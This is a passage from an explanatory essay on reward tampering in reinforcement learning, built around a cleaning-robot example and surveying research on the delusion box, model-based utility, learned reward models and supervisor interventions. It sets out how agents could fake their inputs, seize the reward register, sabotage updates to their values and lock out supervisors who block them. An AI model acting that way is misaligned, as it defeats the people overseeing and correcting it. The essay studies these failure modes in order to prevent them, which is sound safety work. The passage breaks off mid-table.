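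The reward function also has to be state-based, meaning that it scores ordinary facts, such as where the diamonds are, and gives no credit for the later settings themselves. In the register example, if the robot's designer had defined the reward function as "the number in the register", applying the present function to the predicted outcome would give 10 for pressing the button, and the current-reward planner would press it. This supports the objection, from the reader quoted earlier, that an agent might rank tampering highly under its present values.

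Finally, the later settings have to be uninformative, meaning they tell the agent nothing useful about the world that it does not already know. Suppose users raise the reward for a room whenever they spill something there. The robot could then find the spills by reading its own settings, and would have a reason to get people to update them more often. Everitt and Hutter do not count this as tampering, because the robot would be seeking better information, not control over the reward. But the simple claim that the robot has no reason to influence its settings would no longer hold.

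### Scoring a state before visiting it

A current-reward planner must score a dirty room with a pressed button before any such room exists. To do this it needs what Everitt and Hutter call query access, which means the agent can submit any state to the reward function and get back its reward without visiting that state. They think designers could often provide it, since the reward function is usually a computer program. But the program must accept the kind of description that the agent's model produces, so a function that takes camera images cannot score a predicted list of objects.

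A learner that only stores values could not use query access, because it has no predicted state to submit. While its entry for "press" stays at 0, it passes over the button because it lacks information, and it would also pass over a button that started a useful cleaning machine. A current-reward planner can distinguish the two buttons because it can predict that one leads to a clean room and the other to a dirty one. It can therefore reject tampering in advance, using the same ability to evaluate untried actions that seemed to expose planners to tampering.

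For this reason, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list model-based planning among the remedies for tampering. In their proposal, a network learns a reward function from people's feedback on an agent's behaviour. A planning agent can then use the current version of this function to score predicted outcomes. They argue that such an agent has no incentive to change its reward function or to manipulate the register that holds the reward signal. The agent can also ask people about outcomes that have not happened yet, and it adapts sooner when the learned function changes, because it can replan without new experience.

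The remedy requires the learned function to be accurate about states the agent has never visited. Leike and colleagues say it is unclear how to solve this in a principled way, since networks usually give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those they trained on. They suggest training on a wider range of situations, detecting unfamiliar states and deferring to a person, or asking people to judge hypothetical cases. For the cleaning robot, someone could describe the button and mark pressing it as worthless before the robot went near the panel. This is an advantage over a table, but it works only if someone thinks of the button first or the function generalises correctly from other cases.

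A planner that uses its present reward function doesn't correct mistakes in that function, so it may still sweep litter under the rug. Leike and colleagues reproduce an earlier result from Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score under the learned function kept rising while its real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming, another name for specification gaming, and think a better reward function could in principle solve it.

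One suggestion is that designers might have to prevent tampering by strengthening the software and hardware that produce the reward. Everitt and Hutter doubt that isolation or encryption would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather remove the incentive to tamper, which current-reward planning does if its conditions are met. A planner that can't query the reward function has to learn to predict reward from the signals it has received, and those predictions could come to include the rewards of tampering.

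### False inputs to an intact reward function

An agent can also leave its reward function unchanged and give it misleading input. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward function takes a camera image and returns 1 if the room in it looks clean. Cleaning works 80% of the time, while a photograph of a clean room taped over the lens always produces the right image. A current-reward planner that predicts images and scores them with its present function gives cleaning 0.8 and the photograph 1, so it still tampers.

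Everitt and Hutter give a version with rocks and diamonds in which the agent and its reward function share a view of nine squares. The agent can cover those squares with fake diamonds and collect reward by standing in the goal area. The fakes also block the agent's own view, so it would do well to explore first and memorise the route. The agent's need to see therefore limits this kind of tampering when it shares a camera with the reward function. If each has its own camera, the agent can fool the reward function's camera and still see through its own.

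In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study the general case with an imaginary device called the delusion box. All of the agent's observations, including its reward, first pass through the box, and the agent can program the box to change them however it likes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a reward-maximising agent would program the box to show a constant 1.

They also work out how confident such an agent must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes full reward in any world that has no box. The first amount is larger when:

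P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If doing the task yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P passes about 67%. If the average is 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. A high reward from the task therefore delays the use of the box, but doesn't prevent it if further evidence keeps raising P. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as their argument requires.

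The problem can also arise without reward. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations will use the box to show itself that pattern if this is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that aims to predict its observations correctly will make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has written itself cannot teach it much about the world outside. Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs.

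In a footnote, they add that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. Schmidhuber's rule of scoring the future with the present reward function removes the agent's reason to rewrite that function, but it does not help when the function takes observations as input and the agent can falsify those observations.

### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should infer the state of the world from its observations and actions, then compute utility from that inferred state. Hibbard gives the example of dogs that are out of sight and probably resting in the kitchen. Their owner can care about how they are, and judge that they are content, without currently observing them. A cleaning robot built this way would predict that taping up the photograph leaves the room dirty, so it would score that plan 0 and cleaning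 0.8.

Hibbard proves the point for a small artificial world of three on/off variables. The variables repeat a seven-step pattern, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can replace what it sees with values it chooses. The real values let it track the pattern and infer the third variable. If it replaces them, it misses the disturbances, and over time its answers become little better than random guesses, which earn 0.5 on average. The agent predicts this loss, so it does not alter what it sees.

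The proof depends on the disturbances. As Hibbard notes, an agent in a fully predictable world would gain nothing from further observation once it had learned an accurate model. It would then neither gain nor lose by falsifying its observations. Hibbard also says the paper shows by example that some agents avoid self-delusion, but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's (2013) short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares the idea to a person's reasons for not taking methamphetamine. The person's model of the world predicts that addiction would remove their concern for their health and family, and they care about those things now. For this explanation to work, the person must also judge the predicted future by their present values, since the future addict might be satisfied with the result. Basing utility on the modelled world protects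 against false inputs, and current-reward planning protects against changed aims, so an agent that can tamper with both its inputs and its aims needs both.

Rewarding beliefs instead of observations also creates something new to tamper with. Majha and colleagues point out that a cleaning agent rewarded for believing that a room is tidy might edit the memory that holds this belief. It might also rewrite how it updates its beliefs, so that all evidence seems to show a tidy room. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent should score a plan by what it now believes about the future, not by what it will believe then. If the agent plans to write "clean" into its memory, its future belief would score 1, but it now believes the room will still be dirty, so the plan scores 0.

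Connecting the reward function to the right part of the model is harder. The designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, and Hibbard accepts that the specification might later match nothing in the model, or several things at once. Everitt and Hutter add that people may be unable to interpret the model, which may also keep changing as the agent learns. The model will probably represent both real and fake diamonds without a clear boundary between them, but the reward has to depend only on the real ones.

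Hibbard concedes that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer to worries about inaccurate models, but the reward function can still be attached to the wrong part of an accurate model. If a robot's reward function were attached to the part that predicts the image, the robot could correctly predict that the photograph will leave the room dirty and the image clean, and still tape it up.

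## What a learned reward model predicts about tampering it has never observed

A planner can score the button correctly only if it has an accurate estimate of the reward for pressing it. Most planners get their rewards from people, sensors or a program they cannot query, so they have to learn a reward model from the signals they receive. Until the robot tampers with something, all of its signals come from ordinary work, and its reward model has to predict the reward for pressing the button by extrapolating from clean and dirty rooms.

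### A planner that learns to predict reward

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns its reward model in this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, showed that it could match AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules. It converts its past observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. For each action under consideration, it computes the next hidden state and predicts the immediate reward. It also predicts the value of the new state, meaning the return it expects from there on. A tree search compares many possible futures with the help of these predictions. In effect, a future of k steps gets this score:

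r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ v

The r terms come from the reward model, and v is the value function's estimate for the state where the imagined future stops. Other tree searches often estimate that state's value by playing random moves, but MuZero uses its learned value function (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023).

Steve Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) why a planner needs to predict reward as well as value. Suppose the cleaning robot's value function assigns 1 to a dirty room, where a reward is still to come, and 0 to a room it has just cleaned. When the robot imagines cleaning, the value falls from 1 to 0. Without a reward model, the robot could not tell whether the value function was wrong or that step had earned a reward of 1.

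The risk of tampering depends on which of the two predictions the search uses. If the robot looks one step ahead, it scores "panel" as 0.9 times the stored value of being at the panel. That value is about 0 if the robot has been there and never pressed anything, so a one-step search gives the same protection as stored values. If the robot looks two steps ahead, the score becomes 0.9 times the predicted reward for "press", so the protection depends on the reward model.

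MuZero's training adjusts its reward predictions to match the rewards it observed. It therefore learns to predict the reward signal and, unlike a current-reward planner, has no separate reward function for scoring outcomes. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to match the real state of the world, only to support good predictions. If clean rooms and high register readings have always occurred together, a network can predict every reward correctly without representing them separately. Its prediction for a dirty room with a high reading then depends on how it generalises.

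### Two explanations of the same rewards

In the robot's record, clean rooms have a reward of 1 and dirty rooms have a reward of 0. Reward depends on whether the room is clean under the task hypothesis, and on the number in the register, which goes up when the robot cleans, under the register hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict every past reward exactly. Each new observation from more cleaning is also equally likely under both, so their relative odds remain those set by the robot's prior assumptions.

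Pressing the button would distinguish the register hypothesis from the task hypothesis. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to the register hypothesis. Pressing brings a reward of 10 under the register hypothesis and 0 under the task hypothesis. The route through the panel is therefore worth 9p, as with a button that might not work. In a single episode, it beats working if p is above 1/9.

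A robot with many episodes ahead also has a reason to find out. Suppose that one press settles the matter and N further episodes follow, all counting equally. If the press pays, the robot can press every time and get 9 per episode. If it doesn't, the robot returns to cleaning and has lost the reward for one room. The two courses have these expected totals:

Press once, then do whatever pays: p × (9 + 9N) + (1 − p) × N

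Always work: 1 + N

Pressing has the higher total when p > 1/(9 + 8N).

| Further episodes (N) | Pressing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00012 |

With 100 episodes left, the robot should try the button even if it is more than 99.8% sure the task hypothesis is right.

But the low thresholds apply only to a planner that keeps track of both hypotheses and counts the value of what it might learn. Many planners keep a single estimate for each reward. If that estimate were the average of the two hypotheses, 10p, the planner would press only when p was above 1/9, no matter how many episodes remained.

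### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that sufficiently advanced agents would have an incentive to take control of their own reward. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward, it may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. Cohen explains the argument's six premises in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

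Cohen's example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, which removes the usual worry that the designer has chosen a bad goal. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent might model its reward as the number on the box (Cohen's "distal model") or as the number the camera records (the "proximal model"). It can test these models by putting a sheet of paper with another number in front of the lens. Its reward will match the paper, because the box's number reaches the agent only through the camera. Any test that separates the two models will favour the proximal one.

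The argument first assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game, test the guess and then use what it learns. One objection is that training can produce good behaviour without such guesses, as Turner argues about policy gradients. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but not for tasks where the agent has to find out what it should be doing as it goes along. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. This is persuasive for an agent that does earn that much reward in many new situations, but Turner might doubt that training will produce one.

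The next premise is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and so counts the value of information. This lowers the robot's threshold from 1/9 to 1/(9 + 8N). Cohen says the premise can fail, and has designed an agent for which it does. That agent considers many hypotheses that fit its experience reasonably well, and judges each plan by whichever of them predicts the least reward. A robot built this way would use the task hypothesis to give the button a score of 0, and would go on cleaning. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that value information unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

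### How strong a bias would be enough

The agent must also lack a strong inductive bias towards the distal model. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Cohen thinks a chess program would have such a bias, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a physical process that registers the win. A rational chess program would therefore put no effort into testing the longer hypothesis. But an agent that works in the world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

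A common way to formalise a bias towards simplicity is to halve the odds of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to write it down. With 100 episodes ahead, the robot would then test the register hypothesis if it were up to 9 bits longer than the task hypothesis. With a million episodes ahead, the limit rises to 22 bits, which is less than three typed characters. A mild preference for the task hypothesis therefore would not stop an agent that plans far ahead and treats its uncertainty this way from testing the register hypothesis.

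The interviewers suggested teaching the difference directly. People could sometimes hold up a sheet of paper themselves and press a separate button that means "this is not your real reward". Cohen replied that the proximal model could include this as an exception, so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. The exception makes the proximal model slightly more complex but doesn't change the distal model. Enough such exceptions might create the bias designers want, and Cohen would like researchers to look into it.

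Cohen's disagreement with Turner is partly about wording. Cohen would say that a chess program "believes reward comes from winning", where others would say that it just wants to win, and Cohen agrees that these describe the same program. The substantive disagreement is about which hypotheses or values training favours. Cohen's answer relies on simplicity, but nobody can tell from description length alone what a large neural network will learn.

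### What an experiment costs

The argument also assumes that the agent loses little by experimenting. Cohen thinks a very intelligent agent could usually find an experiment that meets this condition, but accepts that the assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. A test would take up much of the time that such an agent cares about.

How people react matters as well. Cohen points out that an agent that tampered on a small scale would soon find itself switched off, and concludes that it would have to secure its position against people first. The same fact makes a careless test expensive. For the robot with 100 further episodes, the threshold changes as follows:

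| What people do after the first press | Pressing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0012 |
| disconnect the button and let the robot go on working | 0.11 |
| switch the robot off if the press brings no reward | 0.11 |
| switch the robot off in any case | never |

Disconnecting the button removes all later gain, so the robot again faces the threshold for a single episode. If people always switch the robot off, it gives up a total of 101 for at most 9. These figures assume that the robot knows how people will react. A test that nobody notices, such as a sheet of paper in an empty room, would bring back the lowest threshold.

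The last two premises are that an agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to gain lasting control of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it. Cohen suggests making the first of these false by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about the rewards it gets before the operator leaves. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) more cautiously calls it plausible that an agent with enough intelligence and access would tamper with its reward mechanism.

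### What the learned values attach to

Byrnes considers a planner that, like MuZero, has learned its reward model and value function and cannot query the real reward function. It works towards whatever its learned values favour, which Byrnes calls its desires. These attach to concepts in its world model, such as food, friends or clean rooms. The planner might also desire the reward signal, but only if training has given that concept value.

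Values change when a reward differs from the prediction. Byrnes pictures the updating procedure as a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires by rules of thumb. One such rule might be to raise the value of whatever the agent is thinking about when a reward is higher than predicted. Byrnes names three considerations that affect whether the reward signal itself gains value this way.

Timing is one factor. If credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the surprise, the clean room would get most of it and the reward signal would get little, because the robot sees the last of the dirt disappear before the number in the register changes.

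Byrnes calls the second consideration "Finders Keepers". Once a concept predicts a reward well, the prediction errors disappear and learning stops, so a later concept that predicts the same reward gains no value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and later learns that certain brain signals predict them too, but this does not make the child want the signals.

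The cleaning robot's predictions can depend heavily on the order in which it learns. Suppose it predicts reward by adding a "clean" weight, if the room is clean, to a "register" weight times the number in the register. After each reward, it changes the weight of each feature present by an amount proportional to the prediction error. Cleaning a room always puts a 1 in the register.

| What the robot takes into account | "Clean" weight | "Register" weight | Predicted reward for pressing |
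|---|---|---|---|
| clean rooms first, the register later | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| the register first, clean rooms later | 0 | 1 | 10 |

All three robots predict a reward of 1 for cleaning a room, but only the one that learned about clean rooms first would ignore the button. The other two predict 4.5 and 9 for the route through the panel. A robot goes to the panel whenever its register weight is above 1/9, the same threshold that applied to the probability p in a single episode.

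Blocking lasts only until the early predictor makes a mistake. Suppose a fault once puts a 1 in the register while the room is dirty. The robot that had ignored the register predicted 0, so its error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, its register weight rises to 0.5. Cleaning the next room lowers both weights, to 0.75 and 0.25, but the robot still predicts 2.5 for pressing the button. In this simple learner, a single fault in the reward channel undoes the protection. Real rewards from sensors or human ratings contain many such faults, so this seems a serious weakness in the argument from blocking.

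The third consideration is the learner's prior over predictors. Byrnes suggests that a learner may give more credit to simple functions of what it senses than to abstract knowledge, but is unsure how this works in the brain. A robot with this bias would give more credit to a score displayed on a screen than to a hidden register it knows about only from a wiring diagram, and might then try to change the score.

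### Weak and strong drives for reward

Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, where the learner wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong drive, where it cares about nothing else. He expects a weak drive at most, because credit spreads over many concepts. The robot with two weights of 0.5 has a weak drive, since it also values clean rooms.

A weak drive can still lead to tampering if the button's reward is large enough. That robot goes to the panel because the button gives ten times the reward for cleaning, and if the button gave 1,000, a register weight just above 1/900 would be enough. Capping the register at 1 would help, because the route through the panel would then score at most 0.9, and even a strong drive would not make the robot prefer it to reliable cleaning. The cap would help less if cleaning often failed. Cohen's magic box never shows more than 1, but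 the agent still gains by ensuring that it always receives that maximum.

Byrnes proposes finding the reward signal in the planner's model of the world and fixing its value at neutral, though this requires tools that can locate the signal. Byrnes thinks a robot whose operator holds a remote control with a reward button might or might not want to grab the remote.

A planner that values things other than reward can still have reason to tamper. If it wants clean rooms, it might realise that future updates could change what it wants, and interfere with the update process to prevent this. Byrnes expects such sabotage by default, unless the planner has come to value the updates themselves. This sabotage would be tampering without reward-seeking, much like that of the planner that avoids its user to protect its present settings.

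### Better planners and better predictions

Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and human decision-making, takes the opposing view that more capable planners will come closer to maximising reward. On this view, people also choose by estimated future reward but estimate it badly, because they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how good each one seems. Someone may refuse a machine that offers a lifetime of simulated pleasure because the grief of the people left behind is so easy to imagine. A system that accurately estimated the total future reward of each action, and chose the action with the highest total, would not make such errors.

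This is a strong objection to relying on blocking in the robot's case. The reward for pressing the button really is 10, so a reward model that predicts 0 is wrong, and designers generally try to make their models more accurate. Cohen makes the related point in the interview that a training algorithm with a good model of the world can test behaviour on imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. Evolution could not do this, which is why it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks.

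Byrnes can answer that a planner's knowledge and its values can be separate structures. The robot's model of the world could correctly predict that pressing puts 10 in the register while its reward model still gave that outcome 0. No observed reward contradicts the 0 until the robot presses. So Herd's conclusion follows if the planner works out future rewards from everything it knows, including the wiring diagram, but not if it looks up a learned value for each predicted outcome, however good its predictions become. Herd also expects that a planner would need a long preparation before it could tamper safely, and that its other motives would influence it during that time.

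Experiments have begun to show what reward models predict when their training data contains no tampering. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used seven simulated tasks where the learner could get unearned reward. In one, a robot arm received a bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames, as if it had found a hidden button. They first trained a reward model on data without such bonuses. Their method then checks each surprising new experience by forecasting how the learner would behave after training with it and without it, and scoring both forecasts with the current reward model and value function. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

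Learners with this check did about as well as learners trained on the true reward, while the same learners without it exploited the bonuses. The check applies the idea of current-reward planning to learners that otherwise store values. Opryshko and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training the learner on a frozen reward model's predictions without any check. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

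In most of these tasks, a reward model that had never seen the bonus did not lead the learner to it. This agrees with Byrnes's account, but the networks were small and had no wiring diagram from which to infer the bonus, so the experiments do not show whether a planner with Herd's kind of foresight would predict it. The result also depended on clean data at the start. In a test on one task, learners with the check but without that earlier training did no better than learners without the check.

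### Search that finds mistakes in the reward model

A planner can also do badly because its reward model gives a high score to something that brings no reward. Suppose the cleaning robot has only worked with the lights on. In the dark its camera shows no dirt, and its reward model predicts a reward of 5 for switching off the lights, but the actual reward is 0.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Reward signal received | Room |
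|---|---|---|---|
| clean the room | 1 | 1 | clean |
| press the button | 10 | 10 | dirty |
| switch off the lights | 5 | 0 | dirty |

Searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to pick an overrated one, as happens with stored values. If 256 equally good plans have independent, normally distributed errors in their predicted rewards, the plan that looks best will on average be overrated by about 2.8 times the errors' standard deviation, and considering more plans increases this overestimate.

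In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect in simulated robots. Their planner started from a policy that imitated earlier behaviour, generated 256 variations of its plan at each step, and gave more weight to those that a learned reward model scored highly. The reward model learned from choices that people or a program made between pairs of recordings. In most experiments the planner used the true simulator to predict outcomes, so errors in those predictions could not explain the failures.

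In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The imitating policy opened it in 10 out of 10 runs, with an average true return of 898. Planning hard with the true reward raised the return to 1,090. Planning hard with a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons lowered it to 216, 76% below the imitating policy, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it. With a reward model trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, the arm sometimes moved into a corner it had never visited in the data and stayed there.

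The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, did not reveal the problem. The model trained on human comparisons agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, the best result of any model in the study. But those comparisons came from ordinary recordings, and the planner needed correct rankings of its own unusual plans. One model with 88% accuracy on the held-out comparisons had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return on the plans the planner was considering. The same could happen with tampering, since a reward model's accuracy on clean and dirty rooms is little evidence of what it will predict for a pressed button.

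In a task with a window, more search helped at every number of comparisons that Bakshi and Bose tried. In the drawer task, 2,000 comparisons made hard search safe. Collecting comparisons from the planner's own attempts also helped. When these made up half of the 500 comparisons, the average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

Models of outcomes have similar weaknesses. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examines plans that look successful only because they exploit errors in a learned model of what will happen. It can also be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a learner is exploiting errors in its reward model, exploiting errors in its outcome model, or reward hacking. In one run by Opryshko and colleagues with the frozen reward model and no check, a simulated walking robot's predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve, while its real performance collapsed.

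This failure is error-seeking rather than reward-seeking, because the search favours cases where the model overestimates reward, and the resulting plan does not bring the reward signal. In Turner's choice between reward and the completed task, a robot that switches off the lights gets neither. The distinction is less clear when the learned model is the reward function, as in the proposal by Leike and colleagues, because the high score is then the reward. Exploiting it is specification gaming.

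If the reward comes from outside the model, experience would correct the prediction for the lights but confirm the prediction for the button, as it does with stored values that are too high.

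## What happens after tampering has been tried

Stored values keep the robot away from the button only until it has some experience of pressing it. A single press can end this protection, because the update rule treats the 10 in the register like any other reward signal.

### How one press spreads through the table

Suppose the robot has cleaned many rooms, so its entry for "work" is close to 1. Then a random choice takes it to the panel, where it presses the button. The update raises "press" from 0 to 5. The entry for "panel" stays at 0, because the robot updated it on arrival, when both entries at the panel were still 0. The robot therefore goes back to cleaning. On its next visit to the panel, the update for "panel" uses the new value of "press" and gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. This is higher than the entry for "work", so the robot now prefers the panel.

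| Trips to the panel, each with a press | "Press" | "Panel" | Choice in the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | work |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | work |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | panel |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | panel |

With more presses, the two entries approach 10 and 9, and the robot seeks reward in Turner's behavioural sense.

A learner that trains again on stored steps would not need the second visit. Replaying the first trip after the press would raise "panel" to 2.25 immediately. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) propose replaying the most surprising steps most often, meaning those whose outcome differs most from the stored estimate. They tested this on a chain of n steps, each with one right action and one wrong action that ended the episode. The only reward came at the end, so random choices reached it with probability 1/2ⁿ. The memory held one success among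 many failures, and replaying surprising steps first cut the number of updates needed by orders of magnitude.

A press would be very surprising to the cleaning robot, so this method would replay it often. It might not replay the trip to the panel until later, because the trip brought no reward and looked unsurprising at the time. Schaul and colleagues point out that this problem occurs when a table's values start at 0 and the learner always replays the most surprising step. Their final method gives every stored step some chance of replay.

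After the press, a planner that learns its reward model from the signals it receives, with the same learning rate, predicts 5 for pressing. It scores the route through the panel at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and takes it in the next episode, one visit sooner than the table learner. A current-reward planner whose reward function counts clean rooms still scores the route at 0, so it is now the only one of these learners that ignores the button.

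### The chance of a first press

Designers often make a learner choose at random some of the time so that it keeps exploring. If the robot does this in 10% of its choices, it picks "panel" over "work" 5% of the time. At the panel the two entries are tied, so it presses on half of its visits. The chance of a first press is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per episode. The first press takes 40 episodes on average, and there is about a 92% chance that it happens within 100. The second visit takes another 20 episodes on average.

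The robot is much less likely to try tampering if it requires a long sequence of actions. Suppose the robot must perform ten exact acts to open the panel and press the button, and at each step it prefers something else. Each act then has a 5% chance, and all ten together have a chance of 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. At one episode per second, the first press would take about 320,000 years on average. A million simulated robots that pooled their experience would need about four months.

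*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* calls this kind of problem a combination lock.

As that 2023 monograph explains, a learner that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess the whole correct sequence of actions at once, because a partly correct one earns nothing. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues likewise note in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) that Q-learning can need exponentially many episodes when its values start at 0 and it explores by taking occasional random actions.

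Most of the waiting comes before the first success. That success raises only the entry for the tenth act. To raise the entry for the ninth, the robot has to repeat the first nine acts, which is 20 times as likely as performing all ten by chance. Each earlier entry requires one fewer act, so the chance of raising it is 20 times higher again. Once the values have spread back to the first act, its entry is 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, and the robot prefers it to cleaning.

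A figure like 10⁻¹³ applies only if the robot reaches the button by chance alone. The task itself can lead a learner to tamper, as it did in the robot-arm experiment by Opryshko and colleagues. Random movements were very unlikely to hold the arm in the hidden region long enough to earn the bonus. But each episode placed the arm's target at random, and the learner found the bonus once a target happened to fall inside the region.

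An example of someone else tampering can also spare the learner from having to discover it by luck. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) used one demonstration to cut the search in the chain task of Schaul and colleagues from exponential to quadratic in the number of steps. The learner could start one right action away from the reward instead of always starting at the beginning. A cleaning robot trained this way on a recording of a technician at the panel might learn the ten acts quickly.

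Some model-free learners also explore systematically. Jin and colleagues start every stored value at the highest possible return and add a bonus that shrinks as the learner repeats an action. They prove that this form of Q-learning loses little reward while it learns, within a modest factor of the least that any method could lose. It would work through a combination lock efficiently even though it stores no model. A model-free learner can therefore lack the protection that comes from rarity, depending on how it explores.

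A robot that keeps choosing at random 10% of the time meets the condition of endless exploration in Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem, even with the ten-act lock, because its chance of success never falls to 0. It will therefore find the button eventually, but the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after an initial period, the number of steps that guarantees accurate values is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. For the simple button, 1/μ starts at about 42. For the ten-act lock, it is around 10¹³. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) describes this dependence on 1/μ as "in general unimprovable". If the robot never tries an action, μ is 0 and there is no guarantee, as *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous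 Q-Learning* (2022) points out. So a robot could clean almost perfectly for its whole working life with a badly wrong value for the button.

### Blocking the button

Suppose the robot has learned to press the button, and its entries for "press" and "panel" have reached 10 and 9. If a technician disconnects the button, each press earns a reward of 0 and halves the entry for "press". The entry for "panel" then falls too, and after six unrewarded visits it is below the value of working.

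A supervisor might instead stop the robot's hand each time and make it return from the panel. Q-learning then updates the entry for "return", because that is the action the robot carried out. The entry for "press" stays at 10, "panel" stays at 9, and the robot keeps going to the panel for no reward. If the supervisor had blocked every press from the start, "press" would have stayed at 0. Blocking therefore keeps a Q-learner from learning the button's value but does not correct a value it has already learned.

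Other model-free learners respond differently. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies decision problems where the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose. The change can depend on the whole policy, so a supervisor can inspect what the learner would do in other states before deciding whether to step in.

They compare Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa, a related method that values the next state by one particular action there instead of the best one. The methods move their entries towards these targets:

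```
Q-learning:       r + γ × (largest entry in the next state)
Virtual Sarsa:    r + γ × (entry for the action the policy picks there)
Empirical Sarsa:  r + γ × (entry for the action carried out there)
```

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions at later steps but ignores them for the present action. It converges if its equations have a solution, but for some problems they have none. All three results assume that the learner actually carries out every action in every state infinitely often, which a supervisor can prevent.

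Black-box search methods, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. This objective favours the policy with the highest reward, including any gained by tampering, although a search may get stuck before finding it.

These rules give different results for the cleaning robot once a supervisor starts to block the button. In the last column, the robot has learned that it can lock the supervisor out on its way to the panel.

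| Learner | When the supervisor blocks each press | When it can lock the supervisor out |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | keeps going to the panel | does not bother with the lock |
| Empirical Sarsa | returns to cleaning after four visits | uses the lock, then presses |
| Black-box search | returns to cleaning | uses the lock, then presses |

None of these learners predicts outcomes before it acts, yet they behave differently after discovering tampering. Knowing that a learner is model-free is therefore not enough to predict what it will do at that point. The learners that respond sensibly to being blocked would also get rid of the supervisor.

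Langlois and Everitt found the same division in experiments. In one, a learner chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and got the other version 10% of the time. Completing the task earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the learner acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the learner received a reward of −3.

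Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Learner | Version chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
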